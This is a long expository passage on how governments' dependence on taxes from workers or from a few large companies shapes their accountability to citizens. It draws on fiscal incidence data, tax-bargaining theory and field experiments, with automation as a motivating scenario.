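Some firms would find it very hard to leave a country. TSMC can't move its Taiwanese factories, and a Danish foundation holds most of the votes in Novo Nordisk. Governments can tax such firms more heavily than a company whose main asset is software. But factories wear out, and firms can build the replacements abroad. TSMC, for example, has committed to investing $165 billion in the United States.

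International rules also reduce the reward for leaving. Under an agreement reached in 2021, large multinationals should pay an effective tax rate of at least 15 per cent in each country where they operate, and if one country charges less, others may collect the difference. Cronin cites an estimate that the agreement could eventually bring Ireland another €5 billion a year. Tax practitioners writing in Finance Dublin think there has been no dramatic departure of companies so far, though they cannot be certain because of confidentiality.

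The rules have a large gap, because in January 2026 governments agreed to exempt American groups from the provisions that let other countries collect the difference. Ireland can still charge these groups 15 per cent on their Irish profits, but a country without such a charge might now be able to offer them a lower rate. Cronin also warns that changes in US tax, trade and industrial policy could alter where these firms locate. The US government, rather than the companies, therefore has some of the power over Irish revenue.

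Irish voters can still remove a government. In 2011, after the financial crisis, they voted out Fianna Fáil, which had led the country for 14 years and lost about three quarters of its seats. But Fine Gael has been in every government since then, and the main parties have long agreed on keeping corporation tax low, so elections have seldom given voters a choice about it.

### Evidence that concentration changes policy

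The most direct evidence comes from Seattle, where the council voted unanimously in May 2018 to charge large companies $275 a year per employee. Amazon, the city's dominant private employer, had already paused planning for a new tower, and the council repealed the tax within a month. Businesses had also paid for a petition to put the tax to a referendum, so the paused tower was not the only pressure. Amazon's leverage did not last. Two years later the council passed a much larger payroll tax and kept it, while Amazon expanded in neighbouring Bellevue.

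Pepper Culpepper and Raphael Reinke found a similar pattern in *Structural Power and Bank Bailouts in the United Kingdom and the United States* (2014). During the 2008 crisis, the American government could press even healthy banks to accept public money, on terms that later made a profit for taxpayers, because those banks depended on the American market. In Britain, HSBC could refuse because it earned most of its profit abroad. A bank's leverage here depended less on its size than on whether it could do without the country's market.

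Ireland's conduct suggests that a government may protect the interests of the large companies whose taxes it relies on. When the European Commission ordered it in 2016 to collect €13 billion from Apple, the government challenged the order in court, saying that it needed to give businesses certainty about tax. In 2021 it joined the minimum-tax agreement only after negotiators changed "at least 15 per cent" to "15 per cent".

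These decisions are equally consistent with a government afraid of losing its largest taxpayers and one defending a strategy it chose long before. Ireland introduced tax relief for exporters in 1956 and its 12.5 per cent rate in 2003, when far less of its corporation tax came from a few companies. Low taxes attracted the companies, so the policy caused at least some of the concentration.

It is harder still to show that concentration has changed Irish policy on anything except tax. Housing, pensions and health care have no obvious equivalent of the Apple case, and nobody can observe the proposals that ministers drop because they expect a company to object.

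## Whether households fund the state or are funded by it

Governments tax their citizens, but they also pay them pensions and benefits and run schools and hospitals. Many households get back more than they pay. If such a household emigrated, the government would save money, so a government with mostly such households might seem to have little financial reason to keep its citizens happy.

Economists use a method called fiscal incidence analysis to work out which households pay into the public budget and which draw from it. They mostly use it to study inequality and poverty.

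### From market income to final income

Researchers begin with a survey of household incomes, and preferably of spending too, because they can't estimate how much VAT people pay without knowing what they buy. They fill the gaps from tax rules and government accounts. In Britain, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) calculates each household's income in five stages. It starts with market income, such as wages, private pensions and dividends. It then adds cash benefits, subtracts direct taxes such as income tax, subtracts indirect taxes such as VAT, and adds the value of public services. The result is final income. The table shows these stages for an invented household.

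| Stage | Change | Income so far |
|---|---|---|
| Market income | | 45,000 |
| Cash benefits | +9,000 | 54,000 |
| Direct taxes | −12,000 | 42,000 |
| Indirect taxes | −6,000 | 36,000 |
| Public services | +11,000 | 47,000 (final income) |

This household pays 18,000 in taxes and receives 9,000 in cash benefits and 11,000 in services. Its net fiscal position, the taxes it pays minus the benefits and services it receives, is 18,000 − 9,000 − 11,000 = −2,000.

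Several of these figures rest on assumptions about who really bears a tax. *Distributional Impact of Fiscal Policies* (Amjad, Lustig and Popova, 2024) describes the usual assumptions, which are that workers bear income tax and social contributions, and shoppers bear taxes on goods. The usual method also assumes that people would work and save just as much without the taxes and benefits. This assumption is tolerable for a single year, but without state pensions many people would save more for their old age.

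### Adding up all households

A government has to cover its spending from revenue or borrowing. If households' benefits and services are set against their taxes, the national accounts reduce to this:

$$N + C + B = G + I$$

Here $N$ is the sum of all households' net fiscal positions, $C$ is revenue from companies and natural resources, and $B$ is borrowing. On the other side, $G$ is spending on collective goods such as defence, and $I$ is interest on the national debt.

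Automation could turn $N$ negative, because people who lose their jobs pay less income tax, spend less and claim more benefits. The table shows an invented country before and after automation, in per cent of GDP.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Taxes from households | 35 | 25 |
| Cash benefits and services to households | 30 | 33 |
| Households' net contribution ($N$) | 5 | −8 |
| Company and resource revenue ($C$) | 4 | 17 |
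| Borrowing ($B$) | 3 | 3 |
| Collective goods and interest ($G + I$) | 12 | 12 |

At first, households pay for their own benefits and services and part of the cost of the army. Afterwards, companies pay for the army and some of the households' benefits. If the government couldn't collect the extra tax from companies, it would have to borrow 16 per cent of GDP a year or cut spending.

Households can still withhold taxes when their total is negative. In the second column they pay taxes worth 25 per cent of GDP, and losing that money would cripple the government unless it could stop their benefits at the same time. The net figure measures what a government would lose if people left the country, while the gross figure is a better measure of what it would lose if they stayed and refused to pay.

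### Who pays in and who draws out

In the year to March 2025, 54.2 per cent of people in the UK lived in households that received more from the state than they paid to it, up from 53.3 per cent a year earlier, according to Financial News' *Taxes and benefits shrink UK top-to-bottom income gap* (2026). The rise may only reflect a shift in the survey sample towards older and retired households, which are much more likely to be net recipients. In the year to March 2024, the ONS classed 90.1 per cent of retired households as net recipients, against 45.8 per cent of the rest.

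$N$ can be positive even when most households are net recipients. If six households each draw 4,000 and four each pay 9,000, the ten together contribute a net 12,000. Non-retired British households pay in more than they receive on average, although nearly half of them are net recipients. Measures of automation's effects should therefore add up the amounts, not just count the recipients.

The main source for the United States is the Congressional Budget Office's *The Distribution of Household Income, 2022* (2026), which divides households into fifths by income. The top fifth paid 70 per cent of federal taxes in 2022, up from 55 per cent in 1979. The lowest fifth paid an average of 1.4 per cent of its income in federal tax, as the Peter G. Peterson Foundation notes, and received public health insurance for people on low incomes worth 48 per cent of that income.

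The Congressional Budget Office counts Social Security pensions and Medicare, the health insurance programme for older people, as part of households' income before transfers. The Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, counts them as benefits. It found that the middle fifth of households were net recipients in 2019, gaining 11 per cent on average, and that in 2021, when the government was sending out pandemic relief, even the second-richest fifth received slightly more than it paid in taxes.

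The pandemic gives a rough test of whether a group's leverage follows its tax contribution. Watson and Kraschel report in *After Pandemic Relief Ended, CBO Shows Federal Taxes Remained Progressive in 2022* that the bottom 60 per cent of households paid 1.3 per cent of federal taxes in 2021 and 12.8 per cent in 2022. Most Americans probably did not lose nearly all their influence for a year and then regain it, so leverage does not seem to follow short-term changes in contribution. A permanent change might matter more, because people knew the relief would end.

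In poor countries, many people with very little income pay more to the state than they receive from it. The Commitment to Equity project applies one method of fiscal incidence analysis across countries. *Fiscal Policy, Income Redistribution, and Poverty Reduction in Low- and Middle-Income Countries* (Lustig, 2017) uses the project's results for 29 such countries around 2010 and finds that in every country some of the poor paid more than they received. In six countries, including Ethiopia, Ghana and Guatemala, extreme poverty was higher after taxes and transfers than before. *Reproducibility package for Taxes, Spending And Equity* (Bachas, Sosa and Wai-Poi, 2025) extends the comparison to 96 countries and finds that taxes and transfers increase poverty in all the low-income ones, usually because consumption taxes cost poor households more than they get in transfers.

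A destitute Ethiopian may be a net contributor to the state while a comfortable British pensioner is a net recipient, but few people would guess that the Ethiopian has more leverage over government.

### Choices that change the result

Researchers usually value a school place or an operation at what it costs the government. If nurses get a pay rise, their patients appear to receive more, even though the treatment is the same. Automation raises the pay of teachers and nurses in the EU model by Bastani and colleagues, so it could make households look more dependent without making them better off. Conversely, if the government could provide the invented household's services for 8,000 instead of 11,000, the household would go from drawing a net 2,000 to contributing a net 1,000.

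Most studies leave out defence, because nobody can say how much of it one household consumes. Others give everyone an equal share or divide it in proportion to income. An equal share of 3,000 would take the household from −2,000 to −5,000. Fisher-Post and Gethin (2023), in *Preliminary Estimates of Global Posttax Income Distributions*, assign all taxes and all government spending to individuals in 174 countries. This is useful for comparing rich and poor, but the total cannot be used to measure dependence. When all revenue and all spending are assigned to households, their combined position equals the deficit with a minus sign, even in a country where oil funds most of the government.

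Corporate tax raises a similar problem. HM Treasury's *Impact on households* (2026), published with Britain's October Budget, excludes business taxes. The Congressional Budget Office divides corporate tax among households, and by its figures the tax takes 0.8 per cent of the poorest fifth's income and 2.9 per cent of the richest fifth's. This division may correctly show who ends up poorer. But a nurse whose pension fund owns Apple shares can't stop Apple from paying its tax, so corporate tax belongs in $C$ if the aim is to measure leverage.

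Whether a household counts as a contributor or a recipient probably depends most on the period measured. Suppose a woman receives 8,000 a year in schooling for 13 years, pays in a net 12,000 a year for 40 years of work, and draws 15,000 a year for 20 years of retirement. Over her life she contributes 76,000 more than she receives, yet in annual figures she counts as a recipient for 33 of those 73 years.

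State pensions are partly a return on earlier contributions. Amjad and colleagues point out that treating them purely as handouts creates "false poor", retired people who seem to have no income of their own. In some countries, treating pensions this way doubles or triples measured redistribution. They recommend publishing the results both ways, as upper and lower bounds.

A lifetime calculation shows more fairly whether someone has paid the state at least as much as she has received. It also distinguishes a retired worker from someone whom machines have kept out of work since she left school. But the government has already spent the retired worker's taxes, and she can no longer withhold them. The annual figure is therefore the right measure of present dependence, even though it is unfair to her.

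### Pensioners

People who receive more from the state than they pay in can still have leverage over it, as pensioners do in rich countries. In 2024 Britain's Labour government stopped winter fuel payments to about ten million pensioners. After heavy losses in the May 2025 local elections, it restored the payments to most of them.

In *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003), the political scientist Andrea Campbell studied how older Americans gained this kind of influence. In the 1950s they were less politically active than middle-aged people. As Social Security grew, they became the most active age group. The programme gave them a steadier income and let them retire, which left more time for politics. It also gave them a benefit to defend and made them a group that parties and lobbyists wanted to recruit.

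Rising education could explain some of the increase, but not Campbell's finding about poorer pensioners. Richer people are usually more active in politics, yet pensioners with lower incomes were more likely to take action on Social Security because they relied on it more. When the Reagan administration proposed deep cuts to early-retirement pensions in 1981, the Senate voted 96 to 0 against them. In this case, dependence on a benefit gave people a reason to organise, which increased their leverage.

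International comparisons are less conclusive. Enami and Lustig (2025), in *Income Redistribution Around the Globe*, find that countries with older populations redistribute more, but that could be because they have more pensions to pay. They also find that democracy is associated with less redistribution. These are only correlations, but they are a reason not to treat generous benefits as a sign of powerful citizens.

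### When benefits weaken citizens

Workers whom the government ignores can strike and halt production or services, but claimants who refuse to cooperate usually save the government money. If officials can also decide who gets paid, claimants have a reason to keep quiet.

The political scientist Joe Soss compared two groups of American claimants in *Lessons of Welfare* (1999). People on disability insurance, which had fairly settled rules, tended to think officials would listen to them. Parents on cash welfare dealt with caseworkers who could demand documents and cut off payments. Many thought complaining was pointless or risky, and they were less likely to vote. Both groups lived on public money, so receiving it can't by itself explain the difference.

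A legal entitlement protects claimants less from the legislature than from a hostile caseworker. Ephram Nestor paid into Social Security for 19 years before the United States deported him in 1956 for having once belonged to the Communist Party. The government stopped his pension under a law passed after he had begun contributing. In 1960 the Supreme Court upheld the decision, ruling that workers have no property right in their future benefits. American pensions are secure mainly because tens of millions of people would vote against anyone who cut them, and organisations such as AARP, the main lobby for older Americans, would tell those voters who was responsible.

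A universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone without conditions, would have some of the same protection. No caseworker could withhold it to punish an individual, and almost the whole electorate would have a reason to defend it. But if automation had removed most paid work, people would have little other income to fall back on during a dispute with the government. They could not threaten to stop working, and they would have little tax to withhold.

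Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled the next year that the legislature was free to decide how much to pay. In 2018 Alaskans elected Mike Dunleavy governor after he promised to pay the full amount, but their votes were not enough to secure it. The legislature kept dividends below the old formula in the following years because the state also needed the money for schools and other services.

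Unlike Alaskans, citizens of the Gulf monarchies can't vote out the rulers who provide their generous benefits. Without elections, recipients' leverage is mostly their ability to cause disruption. In January 2005, Russian pensioners blocked roads after the government replaced free bus travel and other benefits with cash. The government then brought forward a pension increase, and many regions restored free or cheap travel. Such protests put pressure on a government only if it is reluctant to clear the roads by force.

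## Whether paying taxes makes governments more accountable

Citizens can put pressure on a government by voting or blocking roads, and those who pay taxes can also refuse to pay. Political scientists call it tax bargaining when rulers give taxpayers services or representation in exchange for their cooperation. If tax bargaining still happens, a government that stops relying on wage taxes might gradually become less accountable to the people who used to pay them.

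### How tax bargaining might work

In Levi's account, rulers who rely on taxpayers have to bargain with them. Force alone brings in less than willing payment would, because taxpayers can hide some of what the ruler wants to tax or move it out of reach. A ruler who promises new roads in return for taxes can easily break that promise, so taxpayers may also insist on an institution, such as an elected assembly, that can enforce it.

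Robert Bates and Da-Hsiang Donald Lien had already modeled such bargaining mathematically in *A Note on Taxation, Development, and Representative Government* (1985). In their model, the ruler chooses policies as well as tax rates, and each group of taxpayers responds by making more or less of its wealth taxable. The ruler gives the most weight to the group whose taxable wealth would shrink most if he displeased it.

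Suppose farmers and merchants want different foreign policies. Each group has a total income of 100, and the ruler taxes both at 20 per cent. Farmers can't hide their fields, so they pay 20 whatever he does. Merchants declare 80 if they like his foreign policy and 40 if they don't, so they pay either 16 or 8. The ruler collects 36 if he pleases the merchants and 28 if he pleases the farmers, so he will side with the merchants even if there are a hundred farmers for every merchant.

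The owners of mobile assets therefore gain most from tax bargaining, which weakens the case that taxes on wages protect ordinary workers. An employee whose employer deducts her tax is in much the same position as the farmers, unless she can work for cash, emigrate or join a strike. A company that can report its profits in another country is in the merchants' position.

Researchers have mostly tested two parts of the argument separately: whether taxation makes citizens demand more of their government, and whether governments then give in. The evidence on citizens' demands is better, because researchers can tax people at random and see what they do.

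### Does taxation make citizens demand more?

In 2016 the provincial government of Kasaï Central, in the Democratic Republic of Congo, began its first citywide campaign to collect property tax in Kananga. It randomly chose which of the city's 356 neighbourhoods collectors would visit first. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) compared these neighbourhoods with the rest. Collectors went from door to door, registered each owner, wrote a tax number on the wall of the house and asked for payment on the spot. Elsewhere, owners had to go to the tax ministry to pay. The campaign raised the share of owners who paid from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent.

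Weigel then measured the share of residents who went to a town hall meeting with officials or put an anonymous evaluation of the government in a drop box. The campaign raised this share by about 5 percentage points, or 31 per cent, which implies an increase from roughly 16 to 21 per cent. Taking part cost the average participant about a day's household income in fares and lost time. The effect showed no sign of fading an average of eight months after the collectors' visit.

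Nearly nine in ten owners in the taxed neighbourhoods still hadn't paid. Those who had paid were no more likely to take part than the others, and participation was associated with being on the register but not having paid. This is consistent with bargaining, because people who haven't yet paid can still offer payment in return for something. One resident complained that the government was doing nothing about erosion and asked, "so why should we pay?" But bargaining doesn't explain why some people who had already paid also took part. Weigel found that the campaign also made residents think the government was more capable, which may have persuaded some that it was worth talking to officials.

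Taxation might also make people less tolerant of bad government even if they cannot refuse to pay. *Taxation, Loss Aversion, and Accountability* (Martin 2016) starts from a finding in psychology that most people mind losing money more than they enjoy gaining the same amount. Suppose a loss hurts twice as much as an equal gain pleases, and a leader who has 100 to spend on a citizen pockets 40 of it. If the money came from foreign aid, she gains 60 instead of 100 and feels 40 worse off than if he had spent it all on her. If it came from her own taxes, she gets back 60 of the 100 she paid, and the missing 40 feels like 80. If she thinks punishing the leader is worth the trouble only when she feels at least 60 worse off, she will punish him for pocketing her taxes but not for pocketing aid.

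Martin tested whether taxation makes citizens more willing to punish leaders, using a game in Uganda in which a "Leader" divided up a shared fund and a "Citizen" could pay to punish him. The money in the fund was either a windfall or a tax taken from the Citizen. Taxation raised Citizens' willingness to punish by about 12 per cent overall, and by 30 per cent among those with the most experience of paying taxes. Citizens played only once, so punishing the Leader could not earn them better treatment later.

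Two events in Uganda in 2012 seem to follow the same pattern. Investigators found that almost $20 million of foreign aid had vanished from accounts in the prime minister's office, and Martin found no press reports of protests about it. In the town of Lira, market traders paid fees to the council. When the council stopped collecting the market's rubbish, the traders dumped buckets of it outside City Hall, and collection quickly resumed. But the rubbish was also driving away their customers, so they might have protested even if they had paid no fees.

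Martin also reports more mixed results from an experiment in Indonesia by the political scientist Laura Paler. Taxation made people more willing to pay for information about their government, but it did not make them more politically active overall.

If Martin is right, employees could become more demanding even though they can't withhold their tax, because they could express their anger through votes or protests. But in *Accountability and taxation* (2023), an experiment from the Chr. Michelsen Institute, a Norwegian research centre, taxation led people to demand more accountability only when it had two features of ordinary taxation: people had worked for the money, and they had held it before the government took it.

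If the result carries over to real taxes, employees whose employers deduct their tax would scrutinise the government less than a shopkeeper who has to pay a tax bill out of her savings, because they never receive the deducted money, even though they earned it. People living on a basic income would also scrutinise it less than the shopkeeper, because they would receive the money they spent on VAT without having worked for it.

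### Visible and hidden taxes

John Stuart Mill suggested in 1848 that people are quite sure they pay a tax only when it comes directly out of their pockets. This describes direct taxes such as income and property tax, but not indirect ones such as VAT, which customers pay through higher prices.

*Do Indirect Taxes Bite?* (De la Cuesta, Martin and colleagues, 2020) tested Mill's idea with another set of games in Uganda. When a direct tax and an indirect tax were equally easy to see, both made players more willing to pay to punish a leader. When the experimenters made the indirect tax harder to see, it had significantly less effect. Players felt less of a loss and had less sense that the budget was their own money.

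A new VAT can still provoke strong public opposition. *Taxation and accountability in sub-Saharan Africa* (Dom, 2018) describes how protests against Ghana's 1995 VAT grew into broader demands for political change and led to the finance minister's resignation. The government withdrew the tax within months and brought it back three years later at a lower rate. Kato and Tanaka (2019) argue that VAT makes people more aware of what they pay, and found that its introduction helped bring about democracy in developing countries.

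De la Cuesta and colleagues reconcile these findings with their own by arguing that indirect taxes become less visible over time. Prices jump when a VAT takes effect, but shoppers soon come to see the new price as normal. Income tax stays visible because people must file a return every year, though less so in countries such as Britain, where most employees never file one.

Governments appear to understand the advantage of hidden taxes. The economist Amy Finkelstein found that American states became more willing to raise road tolls in election years after drivers began paying electronically instead of in cash. De la Cuesta and colleagues warn that people who pay only indirect taxes may get less representation than richer people who pay income tax. By the figures they cite, about 44 per cent of Americans and 43 per cent of Britons paid no income tax even before the recent advances in AI. If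 automation put more people out of work, this group would grow.

### Do governments give in?

In *Does Taxation Lead to Representation?* (2004), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. He found that countries tended to become more democratic when taxes rose relative to the services the government provided, but not when taxes rose only relative to people's incomes. People paying more for the same schools and roads would be an example of the first case. If Ross is right, a government that used AI to provide better services for less tax would face less pressure to democratise.

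Later work gave less support to the idea that taxation itself makes countries democratic. Prichard, Salardi and Segal (2018), in *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy*, used better data on government revenue and several statistical methods. They found strong evidence that revenue from sources other than tax, such as oil, is associated with less democracy, but their results on taxation were less conclusive. An oil-rich government may resist democracy because it can afford generous benefits and a large police force, rather than because it collects little tax. We therefore can't infer much from these results about what would happen if wage tax revenue fell without a windfall to replace it.

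Because democracy covers much more than the relationship between rulers and taxpayers, Dom, Morrissey and Tagem (2023), in a later paper with the same title as Dom's, used a narrower measure. This measure, vertical accountability, covers the quality of elections, the right to vote and competition between parties. The scores come from V-Dem, a large database on political institutions, and run from 0 to 100 in this study. The study followed 47 African countries from 1980 to 2019 and compared each country with itself over time. An extra percentage point of GDP in tax was associated with a score about 0.23 points higher.

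This effect is small. The average tax take rose from 12.0 to 15.2 per cent of GDP over the period, while the average accountability score rose by 7 points. On these figures, taxation accounts for about a tenth of the improvement. Dom found almost the same effect using data up to 2015, when it accounted for about 6 per cent of the improvement. Burundi's score fell by more than five points in 2015 alone, when its president pushed through a third term. A country would have to collect over 20 per cent of GDP in extra tax to offset a fall of that size, if each extra percentage point of GDP raised its score by 0.23 points.

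The effect could also run the other way, because people may pay more willingly when they trust their government. To deal with this, Dom and colleagues looked at changes in tax revenue caused by pressure on a country's currency. If such pressure reduces tax revenue but has no direct effect on elections, a later fall in accountability is probably due to the lost revenue. This method gave a larger effect, of between 0.5 and 0.7 points. But a currency crisis can also raise food prices and cause protests, so it might affect elections other than through taxation. A different statistical technique in the same paper gave effects between 0.05 and 0.22, and the lowest was too small to distinguish from zero. Taxation probably has some effect in these countries, but its size is very uncertain.

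Dom and colleagues found no effect of taxation on the checks between branches of government, the accountability of judges, or oversight by the media and civil society. They take this as support for tax bargaining, because that theory concerns the direct relationship between citizens and rulers. It is also a reason for caution, because elections are easier to rig where the courts and the press are weak.

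It is also unclear whether hidden (indirect) taxes affect governments less than visible (direct) ones. In the African data, the estimated effect was 0.34 points for direct taxes and 0.21 for indirect taxes, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, De la Cuesta and colleagues, who used low corruption as their measure of accountability in 195 countries, found that direct taxes were associated with meaningfully better scores and indirect taxes made little difference.

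The link between taxation and democracy may also be particular to Africa. Dom reports that the economist Thushyanthan Baskaran found the link in a wider group of countries, but that it disappeared when he left out the African ones.

Comparisons within a single country avoid some of these problems, because all the local governments work under the same constitution. Gadenne (2017), in *Tax Me, but Spend Wisely?*, studied a programme that helped Brazilian municipalities collect more local tax. They joined at different times, which let Gadenne separate the programme's effect from national trends. Municipalities that joined raised more tax and used it to provide more and better school infrastructure. Extra grants, which municipalities were equally free to spend, did not improve school infrastructure. A mayor who signs up for such a programme may already be planning to build schools, so the timing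 is not quite random. The result also concerns responsiveness, and better schools do not necessarily mean that parents gained any new power over the mayor.

Evidence from rich democracies is scarce. Washington State University's *Higher tax burden, less corruption* (June 2026) describes a study of a US tax change. Until 2017, Americans could deduct all their state and local taxes from their federally taxable income. Congress then capped the deduction at $10,000, which in effect made local taxes more expensive for many people in high-tax areas. The researchers used the cap and counties' property tax levels to estimate people's tax burdens, then compared these with corruption convictions in each federal court district. A 1 per cent higher tax burden went with 4.3 per cent fewer convictions the following year. The effect was stronger where local journalists and the opposition party watched officials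 more closely.

This effect is suspiciously large, since it implies that a 10 per cent rise in the tax burden would cut corruption convictions by more than a third within a year. Corruption cases often take years to investigate and try, so many convictions in that year would be for crimes committed before the tax rise. Fewer convictions could also mean that prosecutors were bringing fewer cases. The study is evidence that the link might exist in a rich democracy, but it is not a reliable estimate of the link's size.

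### Heavy taxation without representation

Most states in history have taxed people without giving them a vote, which suggests that taxation alone does not produce representation. Michael Herb, a political scientist who studies the Gulf monarchies, argued in *Taxation and Representation* (2003) that scholars had generalized too much from Europe. Rulers elsewhere also needed money and collected taxes, but few ended up with a parliament.

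If English kings imposed representation from above, as Boucoyannis argues, there is less reason to expect parliaments to have bargained taxes down. Boucoyannis points out that representative governments in Europe collected more tax per person than others. The American colonists, who made the slogan about taxation and representation famous, never struck a bargain with Britain, and the conflict between British demands for taxes and their own demands for representation led to a revolution.

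Boucoyannis expects citizens to demand more of a state that can already tax them effectively. The Kananga experiment fits this sequence well, because residents made their demands after the government had shown it could find and register them.

Supporters of tax bargaining can reply that their theory predicts representation only where taxpayers can hide their wealth or act together. Tilly found that in Russia, where peasants could do little of either, the tsars made a deal with the landlords and forced the peasants to pay. The reply is fair, but it makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher who calls taxpayers weak only after seeing that they got nothing could explain any outcome.

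Modern autocracies also show why total tax revenue is a poor measure of how much a ruler needs citizens' cooperation. The Soviet Union raised much of its revenue from a turnover tax built into prices in state shops, which citizens could not see or easily avoid. Eswatini, one of the world's last absolute monarchies, collected an average of 21.6 per cent of GDP in tax over the period Dom and colleagues studied, far above the African average. But much of that was its share of duties from a customs union with South Africa, which Eswatini's citizens could hardly withhold. African countries that raised around 17 per cent of GDP in tax had accountability scores ranging from below 40 to about 65.

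### From Kananga to a rich democracy

The residents of Kananga were dealing with a tax collector for the first time. Workers in Denmark or the United States have been in the tax system since their first job, and they already have a vote, a free press and elected representatives to complain to. Getting one more or one fewer tax bill may not change how much they ask of their government. Weigel doesn't claim that the results should change how historians interpret European state building, and applying them to countries with long-established parliaments would be at least as speculative. The experiment also measured what residents asked for, but not what the province gave them.

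Almost all this research, like Tilly's and Levi's history, is about governments that came to collect more from people, not less. The nearest real case of a government collecting less is Uganda, which abolished its graduated tax in 2006 after the opposition had made it a rallying point. All adult men had to pay the tax or face jail. According to Martin, many local observers think that people took less interest in what the government did after the tax ended. If they are right, Ugandan men had enough influence to get rid of an unpopular tax and then lost some of their reason for holding the government to account. But this evidence is observers' impressions, and other things were changing in Uganda at the time.

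### If the labour-derived share falls

None of these researchers measured the labour-derived revenue share. The African studies used total tax, including tax paid by companies, so their results would predict no change in accountability if a government replaced its taxes on wages with equally large taxes on AI companies. If it lost taxes worth 10 per cent of GDP and did not replace them, the 0.23 figure would predict a fall of 2.3 points, less than half of Burundi's fall in 2015. An African estimate is not a reliable basis for forecasting politics in Germany or Japan, but it does not support the idea that elections would collapse because workers paid less tax.

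If companies replace workers as the main taxpayers, Bates and Lien's model predicts that the government will still bargain over tax, but mainly with companies, and will concede most to those that can most easily move their profits. The likely signs would be special tax rates, faster building permits and cheaper electricity for large firms, while voters' legal rights stayed the same.

The experiments suggest that citizens might also ask less of their government if they no longer paid for it out of money they had earned. They would gradually lose interest in how the government spends its money, which would be easy to mistake for contentment. But this might not happen. Campbell's pensioners became more politically active as they came to rely on a public benefit, and people who had lost their jobs to machines would have strong reasons to vote and protest whether or not they paid tax.

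In the data Dom and colleagues studied, about a quarter of taxation's long-run effect on accountability appeared within the same year, and most of the rest followed within about five years. If the timing were similar in rich democracies, and taxes on work fell for a decade in several of them with no decline in accountability, that would be good evidence that their citizens' power no longer depends on paying those taxes.

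## Voluntary tax compliance as a measure of reliance on citizens

How much a government relies on its taxpayers' goodwill is hard to observe because its accounts record a payment the same way whether the taxpayer made it willingly or had no choice.

### Quasi-voluntary compliance

Margaret Levi calls willing tax payment "quasi-voluntary compliance". It is voluntary because people choose to pay, but only "quasi" because the law requires it and the government punishes the evaders it catches. Levi (2019) writes in *Trustworthy Government and Legitimating Beliefs* that people think a government deserves their money when it keeps its promises, follows procedures they consider fair, and can and will punish those who don't pay their share.

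Punishment deters evaders and also assures honest people that their neighbours are paying. Suppose a town has 100 property owners. Ten will always pay, 60 will pay as long as at least half the owners do, and 30 will pay only if the council forces them. If the council pursues the 30, everyone pays. Then, after a scandal, 25 of the 60 stop paying. If the council keeps pursuing the 30, it still has 75 payers. If it can't afford to, only 45 owners pay. That is less than half, so another 35 stop, leaving ten.

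Levi thinks people may pay the same tax for three different reasons. People who consider the government untrustworthy and illegitimate pay only when coerced. Those who trust it pay if they believe it will make others pay. Those who also accept its right to rule pay without being coerced or assured that others will pay. A government whose taxpayers are mostly in the last two groups risks losing their willingness to pay if it breaks its promises.

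### Evasion as a gamble

The economists Michael Allingham and Agnar Sandmo left people's opinion of the government out of their model in *Income Tax Evasion* (1972). Feld and Frey describe it as an application of Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, in which people break the law if they expect to gain from it. In a simplified version of the model, evasion pays on average if

$$p\,(1 + f) < 1$$

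where $p$ is the chance of an audit and $f$ is the penalty as a multiple of the tax evaded.

Suppose a woman owes 1,000 in tax and has a 2 per cent chance of being audited. If auditors catch her evading it, she must pay the tax and a penalty of the same size, 2,000 in all. Evasion therefore costs her 40 on average, compared with 1,000 if she pays honestly. Honesty would be cheaper only if the chance of an audit were above 50 per cent or the penalty were more than 49 times the tax. A cautious person would hide less than a reckless one, but she would still hide something, because the average gain outweighs the risk when the sum is small.

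Most people in rich countries pay nearly all the tax they owe, so audits and fines on this scale can't be the whole explanation. Laboratory experiments suggest that people care about more than the odds of being caught. *40 years of tax evasion games* (Alm and Malézieux, 2020) pooled data from 70 papers and found that compliance also depended on what happened to the money, such as whether it went back to the players or to a real public good, which the gambling model leaves out.

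### When evasion is impossible

The risk of being caught could also explain why taxpayers are honest. A 2 per cent chance of detection is too low a figure for salaried employees, because their employers deduct the tax and report their pay, and a computer can compare that report with their returns. An employee who under-reports her salary is almost certain to be caught, so the gambling model predicts that she will pay regardless of what she thinks of the government.

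Henrik Kleven and colleagues ran an experiment on tax evasion with the Danish tax authority, described in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011). Auditors thoroughly examined about half of a sample of more than 40,000 taxpayers and left the rest alone. People had hidden well under 1 per cent of the income that employers, banks and others reported to the authority, but roughly 40 per cent of the income that no one else reported. The next year, the researchers sent some employees letters threatening an audit. The letters led them to declare more self-reported income but had no effect on their declarations of income that others reported.

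Danes trust their government more than people in most countries do, yet many of them evaded tax when they could. Kleven and colleagues found that whether somebody else reported the income predicted evasion much better than personal characteristics did, which suggests that the self-employed don't evade more simply because they are less honest than employees.

American audits show the same pattern. According to the US Internal Revenue Service's latest report, *Tax Gap Projections for Tax Year 2022* (2024), people misreport 1 per cent of income when employers report it and withhold tax. The rate is 6 per cent for income that others report without withholding tax, and 55 per cent for income with little or no reporting, such as a sole trader's profits.

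People still reported 45 per cent of barely visible income. Some of them were probably being prudent, since a busy shop that declares no profit looks suspicious. But quasi-voluntary compliance can make more difference here than it can for wages, where it has the least scope. Levi's theory may be right about why people pay when they have a choice, yet explain only a small part of a rich country's revenue.

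### Tax morale surveys

Researchers call people's willingness to pay tax even when they could get away with not paying "tax morale". The World Values Survey asks people in many countries to rate "cheating on taxes if you have a chance" from 1, never justifiable, to 10, always justifiable. Afrobarometer asks people in African countries whether the tax authorities always have the right to make people pay. Levi and colleagues used such questions to study whether trustworthy government leads to quasi-voluntary compliance. Levi acknowledges that they had no measure of whether the same people actually paid.

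Survey respondents lose nothing by condemning tax cheats, and those who evade tax have a good reason to do so. In the 1980s, Henk Elffers, Russell Weigel and Dick Hessing compared what Dutch taxpayers admitted to in a survey with what officials had found in their tax files, and found almost no relationship between the two.

Even sincere answers are hard to interpret. Levi cites research in which rural people with poor services often trusted the government more than people with fairly good services, apparently because they expected less. High tax morale could therefore reflect low expectations rather than a government that keeps its side of the bargain. The World Values Survey asks whether cheating on taxes is justifiable, and someone who answers "never" might still openly refuse to pay a tax they consider unjust.

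### Tax gaps

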